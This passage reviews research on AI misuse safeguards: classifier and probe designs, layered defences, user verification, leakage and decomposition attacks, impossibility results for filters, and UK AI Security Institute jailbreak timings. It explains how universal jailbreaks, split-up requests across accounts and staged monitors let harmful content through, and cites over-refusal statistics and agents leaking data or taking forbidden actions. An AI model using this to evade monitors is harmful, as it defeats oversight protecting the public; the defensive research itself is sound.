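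The researchers report this as 2.2 times fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt, though their published rates give about 2.1. With so few vulnerabilities, the ratio is very uncertain. If the two designs were equally robust and every query had the same chance of success, the exchange classifier would account for two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. Universal jailbreaks also took longer against the exchange classifier. Testers found one, which took 100 hours, compared with four for the old design, which took 27 hours on average.

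The exchange classifier increased the computation needed for the safeguards by 50%, because a larger model now had to read the answers. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier about a third of its size in front of it. The small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the larger one. Many false alarms were acceptable at this first stage, since each one led only to a second check rather than a refusal.

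This reduced compute to 27.8% of what the old design used. Staging accounted for only part of the reduction, since a newer version of the larger classifier cut compute threefold by itself. The small classifier used about 77% of the remaining compute because it had to read everything.

The researchers then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which uses calculations the main model has already made. As a language model writes, it produces thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight it has learned, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

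p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe takes very little computation to run. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They average the probe's scores over several tokens so that one stray high score does not block an answer.

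In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then decides those cases using a weighted average of the two scores.

| System | Computing cost (old design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
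| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system needs about a fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier used on its own, which makes it practical to check every exchange.

The newer designs also appear more robust, though the evidence for this is weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Together, the three newer designs had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, less than half the old design's rate. However, Anthropic changed some of the questions and the rewards between rounds, and the classifiers did not all guard the same model.

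The improvement in refusal rate depends on which system is used as the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own version of the old design refused only 0.073%. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The probe alone also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers.

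Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt warned in 2023 that a filter weaker than the main model may not be able to interpret everything the main model can. The probe may help because it works from the main model's activations, which may let it use that model's interpretation of an exchange. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the probe did better than the smaller separate classifier and almost as well as the larger one. However, none of those attacks had been designed to fool a probe.

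Paid testers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in stages, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. When a bounty programme finds no universal jailbreak, that is therefore limited evidence that none exists. In February 2026, researchers published an automated attack on classifiers of this kind.

### Why layers help less than they seem to

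Both companies rely on several layers of protection. Sharma and colleagues compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. How well this works depends on whether the layers share the same weaknesses.

Suppose that two layers, A and B, each miss 10% of harmful requests. The share that gets past both is:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed)

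The result depends on how far the errors overlap:

| Share of A's misses that B also misses | Harmful requests that get past both |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 1% |
| 30% | 3% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 100% (same errors) | 10% |

Even a moderate overlap in errors removes much of the benefit. If B catches only half of what A misses, five times as many harmful requests get through as with independent errors. Testing each layer separately can't reveal the overlap, because each would still miss 10%.

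Some overlap is likely. Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples generated from the same list, so a gap in the list can become a gap in all of them. In the prototype, it also built the classifiers from the same model they were guarding. Determined attackers keep changing a request until it gets past every layer, so the overlap may be smaller on a fixed set of test questions than on the requests they end up using.

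A second layer can still help a lot. Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of their testers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. With refusal training alone, 14% of the prompts succeeded. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the other safeguards.

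Layers that work in different ways may also make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared how their systems scored the same jailbreak attempts. The scores of the probe and a separate classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The probe was trained on much the same examples, so the difference probably came from the information available to it. Its errors were still not fully independent of the classifier's.

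In OpenAI's monitor, the reasoning model checks only what the fast classifier passes on, so it can't catch anything the classifier misses, and a mistake by either one lets a dangerous request through. If the fast classifier catches 96% of dangerous biology content and the reasoning model catches 83.8% of what it receives, the whole monitor catches 0.96 × 0.838, or about 80%. It misses about 20%, more than the reasoning model would miss if it checked everything. Anthropic's final system has the same limitation, because a harmful exchange that the probe fails to escalate never reaches the separate classifier. Checking in stages saves computing power but lets some additional harmful content through.

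Refusal training adds some protection beyond OpenAI's monitor. On challenging prompts from biology experts, ChatGPT agent's training failed to produce a safe answer 12.1% of the time. If those failures were independent of the monitor's, about 2.4% of dangerous requests would get past both safeguards. If they overlapped as much as possible, 12.1% would. OpenAI measured the two safeguards' failure rates on different test sets, so neither figure estimates the real risk. The fivefold difference comes entirely from how much the failures overlap, which can't be measured by testing each safeguard separately.

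Software errors can also defeat a safeguard that works well in tests. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could have the same effect as a jailbreak, as the 128-token error had shown a year earlier. They concluded that developers have to test the complete service as well as the classifiers.

Account review is less likely to miss the same attacks as the filters, because it looks for patterns across many messages. OpenAI expected that someone trying to make a biological weapon would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, which would give reviewers time to notice. But review comes too late if the attacker needs only one answer.

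## 2025: limits that a better classifier does not remove

Anthropic's second generation of classifiers fixed a specific weakness in the first, but some limits do not depend on a classifier's design. Two people can ask the same question for opposite reasons. A harmful project can consist of requests that are each harmless. A classifier that uses little enough compute to run on every request may also be unable to interpret everything the main model can.

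### The same question from two people

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) opens with the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask this, but so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. A filter that has only the text must either refuse the researcher or help the attacker.

A classifier can still estimate how risky the question is on average. Suppose that a share m of the people who ask it are malicious. Answering one of them causes harm H on average, and answering anyone else brings benefit B. Blocking the question then makes sense if

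m × H > (1 − m) × B

If one person in 10,000 who sends a question is malicious, blocking it is justified only when the harm, H, is more than 9,999 times the benefit, B. A better classifier might estimate the malicious share, m, more accurately, but it would still give everyone who sent the same words the same result. Both H and B rise as models improve. If H rises faster, a question that was once worth answering can become one to block.

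Wybitul finds that none of the main safeguards can reliably tell such users apart. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model removes it for everyone. Refusal training and classifiers can respond to context, but nearly all of that context comes from the user, who can invent it.

If the argument is right, models that help less with dangerous requests should also refuse harmless ones more often. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 500 requests that experts had written to get around safeguards. The requests covered weapons, terrorism and crime, and each had a harmless counterpart on a similar subject. Both scores below run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

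| Model | Risk score on dangerous requests | Over-refusal score on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

These results, from models that are now old, only partly fit the argument. The safer models did refuse more harmless requests. But o1's over-refusal score was about a quarter of Claude's, and its risk score was not much worse. This suggests much of Claude's over-refusal came from imprecise safeguards, which developers can improve.

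The harmless requests also had different wording from the dangerous ones. One dangerous request asked for a laboratory protocol for making a chemical weapon, and its harmless counterpart asked for a protocol for making aspirin. A perfect classifier could classify every such pair correctly, so the benchmark can't measure how many real questions are ambiguous. Knight and colleagues left out some subjects, including offensive cyber operations, because it was hard to set objective risk thresholds or to separate harmful uses from harmless ones.

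### Checking who is asking

Wybitul's solution is to get the missing information from outside the conversation. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk, and the developer would attach a check to each category. As the model wrote an answer, a classifier would work out which category it belonged to, and the system would look up whether the user had passed the check for it. If not, the system could refuse and name the check that the user needed. When the classifier was unsure, the system could answer but keep a closer record. Wybitul gives this example for the biology of pathogens:

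| Risk | Example of content | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | None |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method | Proof of identity |
| High | Viral surface proteins | Biosafety certificate |

An identity check costs less than $2 per user. It would mainly deter people and leave a trail for investigators, while the certificate would show that someone can handle sensitive material responsibly. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lists the ingredients of weapons as well as the weapons themselves, which is some evidence that experts can divide a dangerous field in this way. Wybitul accepts that some harmful projects may divide only into pieces that legitimate science needs.

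The proposal is best at reducing false positives. If a developer requires checks only for requests it would otherwise refuse, legitimate users are no worse off, because they can skip the check and be refused as before. Stopping more attackers has a drawback, because the developer must then also require checks for questions it now answers without them.

Wybitul estimates the burden of a deliberately crude system that required a check for every question about pathogens. A keyword search of the topics of a million Claude conversations suggested that it would affect 0.85% of queries. Wybitul thinks developers would probably accept this, since existing classifiers already wrongly refuse a similar share. As with false positives, though, the burden would fall mostly on specialists, and a virologist might need a certificate for nearly every question. The conversations came only from Claude's free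 and Pro plans, so the estimate leaves out companies that use the model through other products.

Nobody has fully solved user verification. Some certificates are hard to get, and some countries don't issue them, which would shut out legitimate researchers there. Wybitul suggests that developers approve such people by hand until local authorities can help. Linking real names to questions also creates a record that someone could leak or use for surveillance.

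Even a reliable check of who someone is does not show what they intend. Many scientists in the Soviet Biopreparat programme would presumably have passed a qualifications check. In September 2026 Anthropic described criminals who stole another organisation's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others. One attacker in the same network claimed to have earned rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies while also breaking into and extorting them. Checking for a record of honest security work would not have exposed this attacker.

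Verification therefore reduces the problem of hidden intent without removing it. It lowers m among the people who can ask a given question, and gives investigators a name if something goes wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI have since set up trusted access programmes based on a similar idea.

### Harm spread over many requests

A filter could judge every request correctly and still fail, because the answers may be harmful only in combination. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a state-linked group got Claude to do much of the work of real intrusions by giving it tasks that each looked legitimate on their own.

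Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, had already given a mathematical account of this problem. They argued that tests of jailbreaks measure the wrong thing, namely whether a model ever produces a forbidden answer. What matters is how much closer an attacker gets to knowing something dangerous. Let p₀ be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer to a dangerous question before using the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The leak is

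leak = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

The logarithm measures how much the attacker's confidence in the correct answer has grown. Multiplying by p₁ gives more weight to cases where the attacker ends up nearly certain. If confidence rises from 10% to 90%, the leak is about 1.98 (using natural logarithms). A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leak is only about 0.02 because the attacker still hardly believes the answer. The measure covers everything the attacker learns from all the model's answers together, whether or not any of them looked harmful.

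Small leaks can add up. If a safeguard limits the expected leak from any one answer to ε, then over k questions

total leak ≤ k × ε + a term for how far the answers depend on one another

The last term is zero if the answers are independent given the attacker's earlier beliefs. To keep the total over 100 questions within a fixed limit, the developer must then hold each answer to a hundredth of that limit.

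Glukhov and colleagues show how much this reduces usefulness, using a simple safeguard that sometimes returns nothing. It answers with probability t, which is ε divided by the largest leak any single answer could cause, capped at 1. Suppose the developer allows a total leak of 1 over 100 independent questions, so ε is 0.01, and the most revealing single answer would leak 0.5. Then t is 0.01 / 0.5, or 0.02, so the model answers one in 50 of the questions the safeguard covers, and its usefulness on them falls to 2% of what it was.

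Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit on what legitimate users can learn under any safeguard, however selective, that keeps the leak per answer below ε. A user can learn at most ε plus two other amounts. The first reflects how much the user's question differs from the attacker's, and the second is what the answer would teach an attacker about harmless conclusions. A historian of medicine might therefore lose almost nothing, while a vaccine researcher who needs the same facts as an attacker could lose nearly everything. Lowering ε lowers the limit for both, but it matters more for the vaccine researcher, because the other two amounts are small.

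They also ran tests with multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry, using models that are now far out of date. In biology, indirect questions extracted about twice as much information as a standard jailbreaking method, and the filter flagged them less often. In chemistry the gap was smaller, and for one of the two attacking models it was not statistically significant.

The theory is hard to turn into a working safeguard because a developer would need to know which conclusions are dangerous and what attackers already believe. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats the full set of harmful intentions as unknowable in advance, so no one can give a monitor a complete list. The limit also applies to guarantees that hold against the most revealing questions an attacker could choose. Real attackers may ask less revealing questions, and they may be unable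 to act on the answers. Glukhov and colleagues show that a guarantee must reduce usefulness, but they do not show how much safety a developer could get in practice for a small loss of usefulness.

### Monitoring across conversations and accounts

Another approach is to judge requests together. This eventually worked in the espionage campaign, where sustained activity triggered detection. Anthropic then investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them. But the group had already broken into a handful of the roughly 30 organisations it targeted. In another analysis, Anthropic counted 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Account review therefore finds a lot of misuse, but we can't tell from this count what share it finds.

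In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested a faster kind of review. A standard monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The new system then groups the request with similar ones from other accounts. If a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model examines the related conversations together and can block the request. About 99% of requests take almost no longer than with the standard monitor alone.

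The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks, each spread over several accounts, among varying amounts of harmless conversation about coding and web tasks.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each conversation separately | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Each conversation separately | 55% | 1.47% |
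| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Monitoring across accounts caught more attacks and caught them earlier. It also stopped some ordinary jailbreaks, because people trying to break the system reused similar attempts on different accounts. But even the harder test had one harmful conversation for every 100 harmless ones, and real attacks are probably much rarer. The refusal rates are also high, since 1.47% is nearly 30 times the rate of Anthropic's newest classifiers on real traffic. Brown and colleagues write that their monitor helps but "does not solve" the problem.

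The monitor depends on related requests looking more like one another than like ordinary traffic. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when they don't. Suppose three accounts each ask for one piece of a harmful project. They might belong to one person who combines the answers, or to three strangers with innocent reasons for asking. If the service can't link the accounts, its records are the same in both cases, so no analysis of those records can distinguish them.

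Sun and colleagues then worked out the best that an ideal monitor could do. This monitor knows exactly what each answer would provide and which requests come from accounts it can link. If legitimate users of the same capabilities are as hard to recognise as the attacker, and the attacker gets only one attempt, the lowest possible success rate for attacks is

1 − b / d

Here b is the number of legitimate requests the developer is willing to block, and d is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. If stopping every attack means blocking 1,000 legitimate requests and the developer is willing to block only 100, attacks still succeed 90% of the time. Interpreting the requests better can't lower this rate, because the ideal monitor already interprets them perfectly.

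An ideal monitor can block far fewer harmless requests when users are recognisable. Sun and colleagues built 91 programming tasks that models refuse when asked for them whole, and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of functionality. To stop every attack, the ideal monitor had to block about 0.8% of the harmless requests when they came from stable, familiar groups of accounts, and 17.54% when they all came from unfamiliar accounts.

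Repeated attempts remove most of that advantage. With familiar users and a 1% limit on wrongly blocked requests, attacks succeeded 37% of the time after two attempts and 92% after sixteen. Practical monitors did worse than the ideal one. In the main test, the best practical monitor that stayed within the false-positive limits let 97.64% of attacks succeed on a single attempt.

One monitor that Sun and colleagues tested, adapted from Brown and colleagues' design, blocked nothing within the same limits. The difference probably comes from the harmless traffic. Brown and colleagues mixed attacks with general coding and web work, while Sun and colleagues included many people who wanted exactly the same pieces as the attacker. How well such monitoring works in practice depends on which mix is closer to real traffic, which can't be determined from public data. Sun and colleagues also tested only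 artificial programming tasks and assumed that an attacker could keep getting unlinkable accounts.

Developers can do the most about that last assumption. Sun and colleagues suggest better ways of linking accounts, a cost for creating new ones, limits on the number of requests, and checks on users' permissions. Like Wybitul's certificates, these measures add information that the requests don't contain. They also share some of the certificates' disadvantages, including less privacy and harder access for honest users.

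Linking activity within one company cannot reveal what someone does elsewhere. Anthropic could see only the part of the espionage campaign that used Claude. In September 2026 it described a China-based developer of military software who used Claude alongside a model running on a private network, which no AI company could monitor. Anthropic shares findings with other companies when it sees that someone has also used their services, but usually after an investigation, not while the model is answering.

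### What a cheap filter can miss

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt argued in 2023 that safeguards must be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a related result about a filter that is weaker than the model. The filter's designers can send the model prompts and study its answers while they train the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's internal workings. It must also accept nearly all harmless prompts, since otherwise it could block everything.

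The paper's main theorem applies to any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts. For each such source, there exist a language model and a second source of prompts that takes about as much computation to run as the first. Prompts from the second source can make the model produce harmful output, but no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish them from the harmless prompts.

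The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to create but take at least a chosen amount of computing time to solve, even with many processors. No one has proved that they exist, but cryptographers proposed a plausible candidate in 1996 and have since constructed others.

Ball and colleagues prove further results under other assumptions. In the table, a filter is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its task. A one-way function is easy to calculate but hard to reverse.

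| What the filter checks | Assumption | Filters that fail | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | Any that are significantly faster than the model | None |
| Prompts | One-way functions exist | Any efficient filter | The model shares a secret key with the attacker |
| Prompts | Public-key encryption exists | Any efficient filter | The attacker uses a public key that belongs to the model |
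| Answers | Time-lock puzzles exist | Any efficient filter, even one slower than the model | The filter has no direct way to measure the harm an answer does |

The two results that involve keys cover more powerful filters, but they apply only if the model cooperates with its attacker. The result on answers matters only where harm is hard to recognise because, as Ball and colleagues point out, filtering answers is easy if anyone can tell whether an answer is harmful. Practical instructions for making a known chemical weapon are fairly easy to recognise, so the theorem gives little reason to expect output classifiers to fail there. It is more relevant to new research in biology, where even experts may not know what a result would make possible.

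All of these theorems prove only that some model exists for which filtering fails, not that it fails for every model or for any model now in use. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their main proof behaves in a contrived way, but they reply that cryptographers have often seen artificial-looking weaknesses become real ones. Their example is a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which exploited a flaw once regarded as theoretical. That is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but it isn't evidence that today's models have the weakness.

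The main theorem rules out a general method that is guaranteed to produce, for every model, a working external filter that uses little compute. A developer can't argue that its filter must be safe merely because it trained the filter well enough. For a particular model, such a filter might still stop every attack that anyone can find.

The theorem also gives no estimate of how much effort a real attack takes. A real attacker has to search for prompts that work on an existing model, whereas the proof chooses the model and the prompts together. The theorem is compatible with all the times that Anthropic's testers needed to find universal jailbreaks, and it would be compatible with ten minutes or ten years. Only testing can show roughly how long an attack on a given system takes.

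Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that judgement has to be built into the model itself. They add that if a filter were as capable as the model, it would be unclear why anyone should use the untrusted model, or how to make the filter itself trustworthy. This objection is weaker for the narrow filters that developers use now. A classifier may need extensive knowledge of chemistry to recognise a weapon, but it doesn't need the main model's other abilities.

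The theorem doesn't cover filters with access to the model's internal workings, such as Anthropic's 2026 probe, which reads the model's activations. Such a probe might catch a disguised request from traces of the model working out the request's meaning, but the theorem doesn't show that this works. A simple probe can detect only patterns it has learned to recognise, and an attacker may find requests that the model understands but the probe misses.

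Better access to activations doesn't remove the other two limits either. Sun and colleagues prove that a model's activations can't be used to tell whether unlinked accounts are combining their answers, because the requests that produce those activations would be the same either way. The same reasoning applies to hidden intent. If two people send the same model identical text, its activations as it reads that text are identical too.

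## December 2025 to February 2026: how long safeguards held against expert testers

Anthropic and OpenAI had timed or counted attacks on their own products, but each chose its own questions and standard for success. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, had tested more than 30 advanced models from many developers. In December 2025 it published its first overview of the results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which does not name the models or companies.

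### What the testers timed

The institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The institute reports that these jailbreaks reliably produced answers to forbidden questions that were about as accurate as those a similarly capable model would give without safeguards. To judge whether safeguards are improving, it compares how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, because a safeguard that fails in minutes and one that lasts a month both count as broken.

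The UK AI Security Institute's main comparison is between two leading models released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later model's safeguards took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. The jailbreaks succeeded 98% of the time on the earlier model and 89% on the later one. The newer safeguards took about 40 times longer to break, but did little to limit what the attacker could get afterwards.

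The institute credits this kind of progress to several companies' extra layers of protection, including OpenAI's deliberative alignment, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and more effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. Davies, who works on the institute's tests, said a forecast of seven hours would have been very good news six months earlier.

Seven hours is still only a working day. The institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. This is plausible, but the institute gives no measurement. A novice may not have to develop one if an expert publishes a jailbreak and the developer is slow to fix it, which is how the institute's own tester broke the earlier model.

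Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the tester's skill and on what the tester has learned from breaking other systems. The institute's team has also developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders improved. If testers keep getting better, a safeguard that lasts seven hours one year and seven hours the next has improved.

The institute sometimes tests a version of a model whose safeguards differ from those the public gets. It warns that the success rates for the two models measure only how often they complied, not whether the answers were accurate or a novice could use them. The times can't be compared with those from Anthropic's public challenge, where each of the four winners needed at least 33 hours, because the questions, the testers and the standard for success were all different.

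### Where protection was thin

The institute also compared developers, subjects and types of access. The differences were large even among recent models.

| What differed | Faster to break | Slower to break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (biological misuse) | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| Subject (same model) | 10 minutes for a request outside biological misuse | 5 hours for biological misuse | 30 |
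| Type of access | 20 minutes for an open-weight model | 5 hours for a well-defended closed model | 15 |

The UK AI Security Institute thinks the gap between developers' safeguards usually comes from how much effort each developer puts into them and which of its models it chooses to protect best. A company may have a strong classifier but not use it on every product.

The gap between subjects arises partly because some classifiers cover only one subject. Some subjects are also easier to defend because they have fewer harmless uses, so a developer can block more requests without frustrating many customers. Cybersecurity is harder to defend because so much of the work is dual-use. Coverage was also uneven within subjects, and models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

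The institute doesn't identify the non-biological request that took 10 minutes, so the comparison can't show how well any developer's safeguards worked for chemistry or cybersecurity in 2025. A result for cybersecurity came in spring 2026. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. Six hours is much longer than 10 minutes, which suggests that safeguards can hold for hours outside biology too.

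Open-weight models were quick to break because their users can cheaply remove the refusals, and the developer can't repair the weakness afterwards.

### Capability hardly predicts robustness

If smarter models were better at refusing harmful requests, as some people hoped in 2022, developers could expect much of the problem to go away as models improved. The institute tested this idea with results from a public competition held in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the competition in detail.

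Almost 2,000 people in the competition attacked 22 models acting as agents, which carry out tasks with tools as well as answering questions. They competed for $171,800 in prizes across 44 invented settings, each with rules that the agent was supposed to follow. For example, a participant might try to make a medical assistant reveal another patient's records. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or about 3.4% of the time. The organisers then ran a selection of 4,700 successful attacks on 19 models. Most models broke nearly all of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts.

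The institute's chart compares each model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how well it resisted the chosen attacks. A straight line fitted to the points had an R² of 0.097, meaning that differences in capability, as measured by GPQA, account for about 10% of the variation in robustness. Knowing a model's GPQA score would reduce the typical error in guessing its robustness by only about 5%, because √(1 − 0.097) is 0.95.

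The relationship is still positive, as Davies points out, so more capable models tended to be slightly harder to break. The correlation is √0.097, or about 0.31, but with so few models that estimate is very uncertain. If the chart covers the 19 models in the benchmark, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.67. The data are therefore consistent with both no relationship and a fairly strong positive one.

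Comparisons of individual models also suggest that capability and robustness are only weakly linked. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but differed greatly in how well they resisted attacks. GPT-4.5 was roughly ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but its robustness did not improve to match. Longer reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust and hardly helped o3-mini at all.

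The competition is an imperfect guide to biology because it mostly tested whether agents would leak data or take forbidden actions. The chart also measures resistance to a fixed set of attacks, many developed against other models, whereas a determined attacker would adapt to the specific model. GPQA covers only one kind of ability, and Davies calls it a flawed measure.

The UK AI Security Institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources developers put into building, testing and deploying them. This is a judgement based on two years of testing, as the institute publishes no figures for what any company spent. The best evidence for it is the model that took 10 minutes to break on one subject and 5 hours on another, since a difference in general capability can't explain a gap within a single model. Part of the gap may still be because biological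 misuse is easier to separate from ordinary use.

The institute adds that greater capability can make a system easier to attack if its monitor doesn't keep up, as Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt argued in 2023.

### What the models could do by then

Models' capabilities improved alongside some of the safeguards. The institute measures progress in cybersecurity by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model can complete half the time. This rose from less than 10 minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. The institute calls eight months an upper bound, so the real pace may have been faster. In 2025 it also tested the first model to complete a task that normally requires more than ten years of experience.

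Later estimates of the doubling time were shorter. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then did substantially better than that trend predicted. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

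In December 2025 the institute said that models still struggled with realistic attacks that required many steps. Soon afterward, a later version of Mythos Preview completed both of the institute's simulated network attacks, succeeding in six of ten attempts at one and three of ten at the other. Both networks were undefended, and the model started with access to them, so neither test shows what it could do against a well-protected company.

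The institute asked models to work out why laboratory experiments in biology and chemistry had gone wrong. The best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts with doctorates or similar experience. The experts scored 44% in biology, so a score 90% higher would be about 84%. Novices may benefit most from this kind of help, since they are the least able to diagnose failed experiments themselves.

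The institute also tested whether models help people without a scientific background write a protocol for viral recovery, which means producing live virus in a laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher for people who used a model than for people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, or a success rate of 54%. If 2% had succeeded, the same ratio would raise the rate to about 9%. The institute doesn't give the success rates, so the practical size of the effect is unclear.

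A feasible protocol is also only a plan. The institute reports that in its internal studies, novices with access to a model succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. This doesn't prove that the extra questions helped, because more persistent participants may have both asked more questions and worked more carefully.

### Why 40-fold is not a growth rate

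Comparing the 40-fold rise in jailbreaking time with the doubling time for cyber capability can make safeguards look far ahead. A quantity that doubles every eight months grows by a factor of 2^(6/8), or about 1.7, in six months, while one that grows 40-fold in six months doubles about every five weeks. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* encourages this reading by describing the result as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. Such readings could matter because the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists policy decisions among the uses of the institute's findings.

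The comparison is wrong, mainly because the 40-fold figure comes from two models that the institute picked as an example. The institute also got past the biological misuse safeguards on a recent model from another developer in 30 minutes. If that were the later model, the rise would be threefold.

The 40-fold comparison uses only two models, while the doubling time comes from a curve fitted to the best models over a longer period. The curve has weaknesses, such as the small number of models and the scarcity of long tasks, but no single model affects it much. When the UK AI Security Institute left out each model in turn, its estimate of 4.7 months stayed between 4.1 and 5.0.

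The starting point of 10 minutes is also unusually low, because it covers only the time an expert took to find and apply a publicly known weakness, not the work of discovering it. The 7 hours include developing a new jailbreak. If the tester had also had to develop one from scratch for the earlier model, the ratio would have been smaller.

Much of the rise probably reflects a single change, from a model with little protection to one with several layers. A developer can't repeat the gain from adding its first classifier. The institute's results give no sign that the growth continued at the same rate. At that rate, the next model six months later would have taken about 280 hours to break, and the one after that more than 11,000 hours, or over five years of full-time work.

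Even two reliable growth rates would not show whether safeguards were keeping pace. The 40-fold figure is for biology and the doubling time is for cybersecurity, and neither measures harm. A model that can complete tasks twice as long might be slightly more dangerous, or it might be the first that can complete an attack without help.

### Novices with several models

The institute's testers are experts at breaking safeguards. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, instead tested people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. It measured how much better they did with language models than with the internet alone. The tasks were "in silico", meaning done on a computer, so nobody worked in a laboratory.

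Ten participants, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one coding task each, either with models or without. The tasks came from eight sets of biology problems, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models could use several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compare their answers.

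Access to models raised accuracy about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of accuracies. On a test of practical problems with human pathogens, novices scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without.

Novices with AI models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets for which the researchers had expert scores. On one virology test, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. But the experts had no AI and spent only 15 to 30 minutes on each question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on that test. With equal time, the experts might have outscored the novices.

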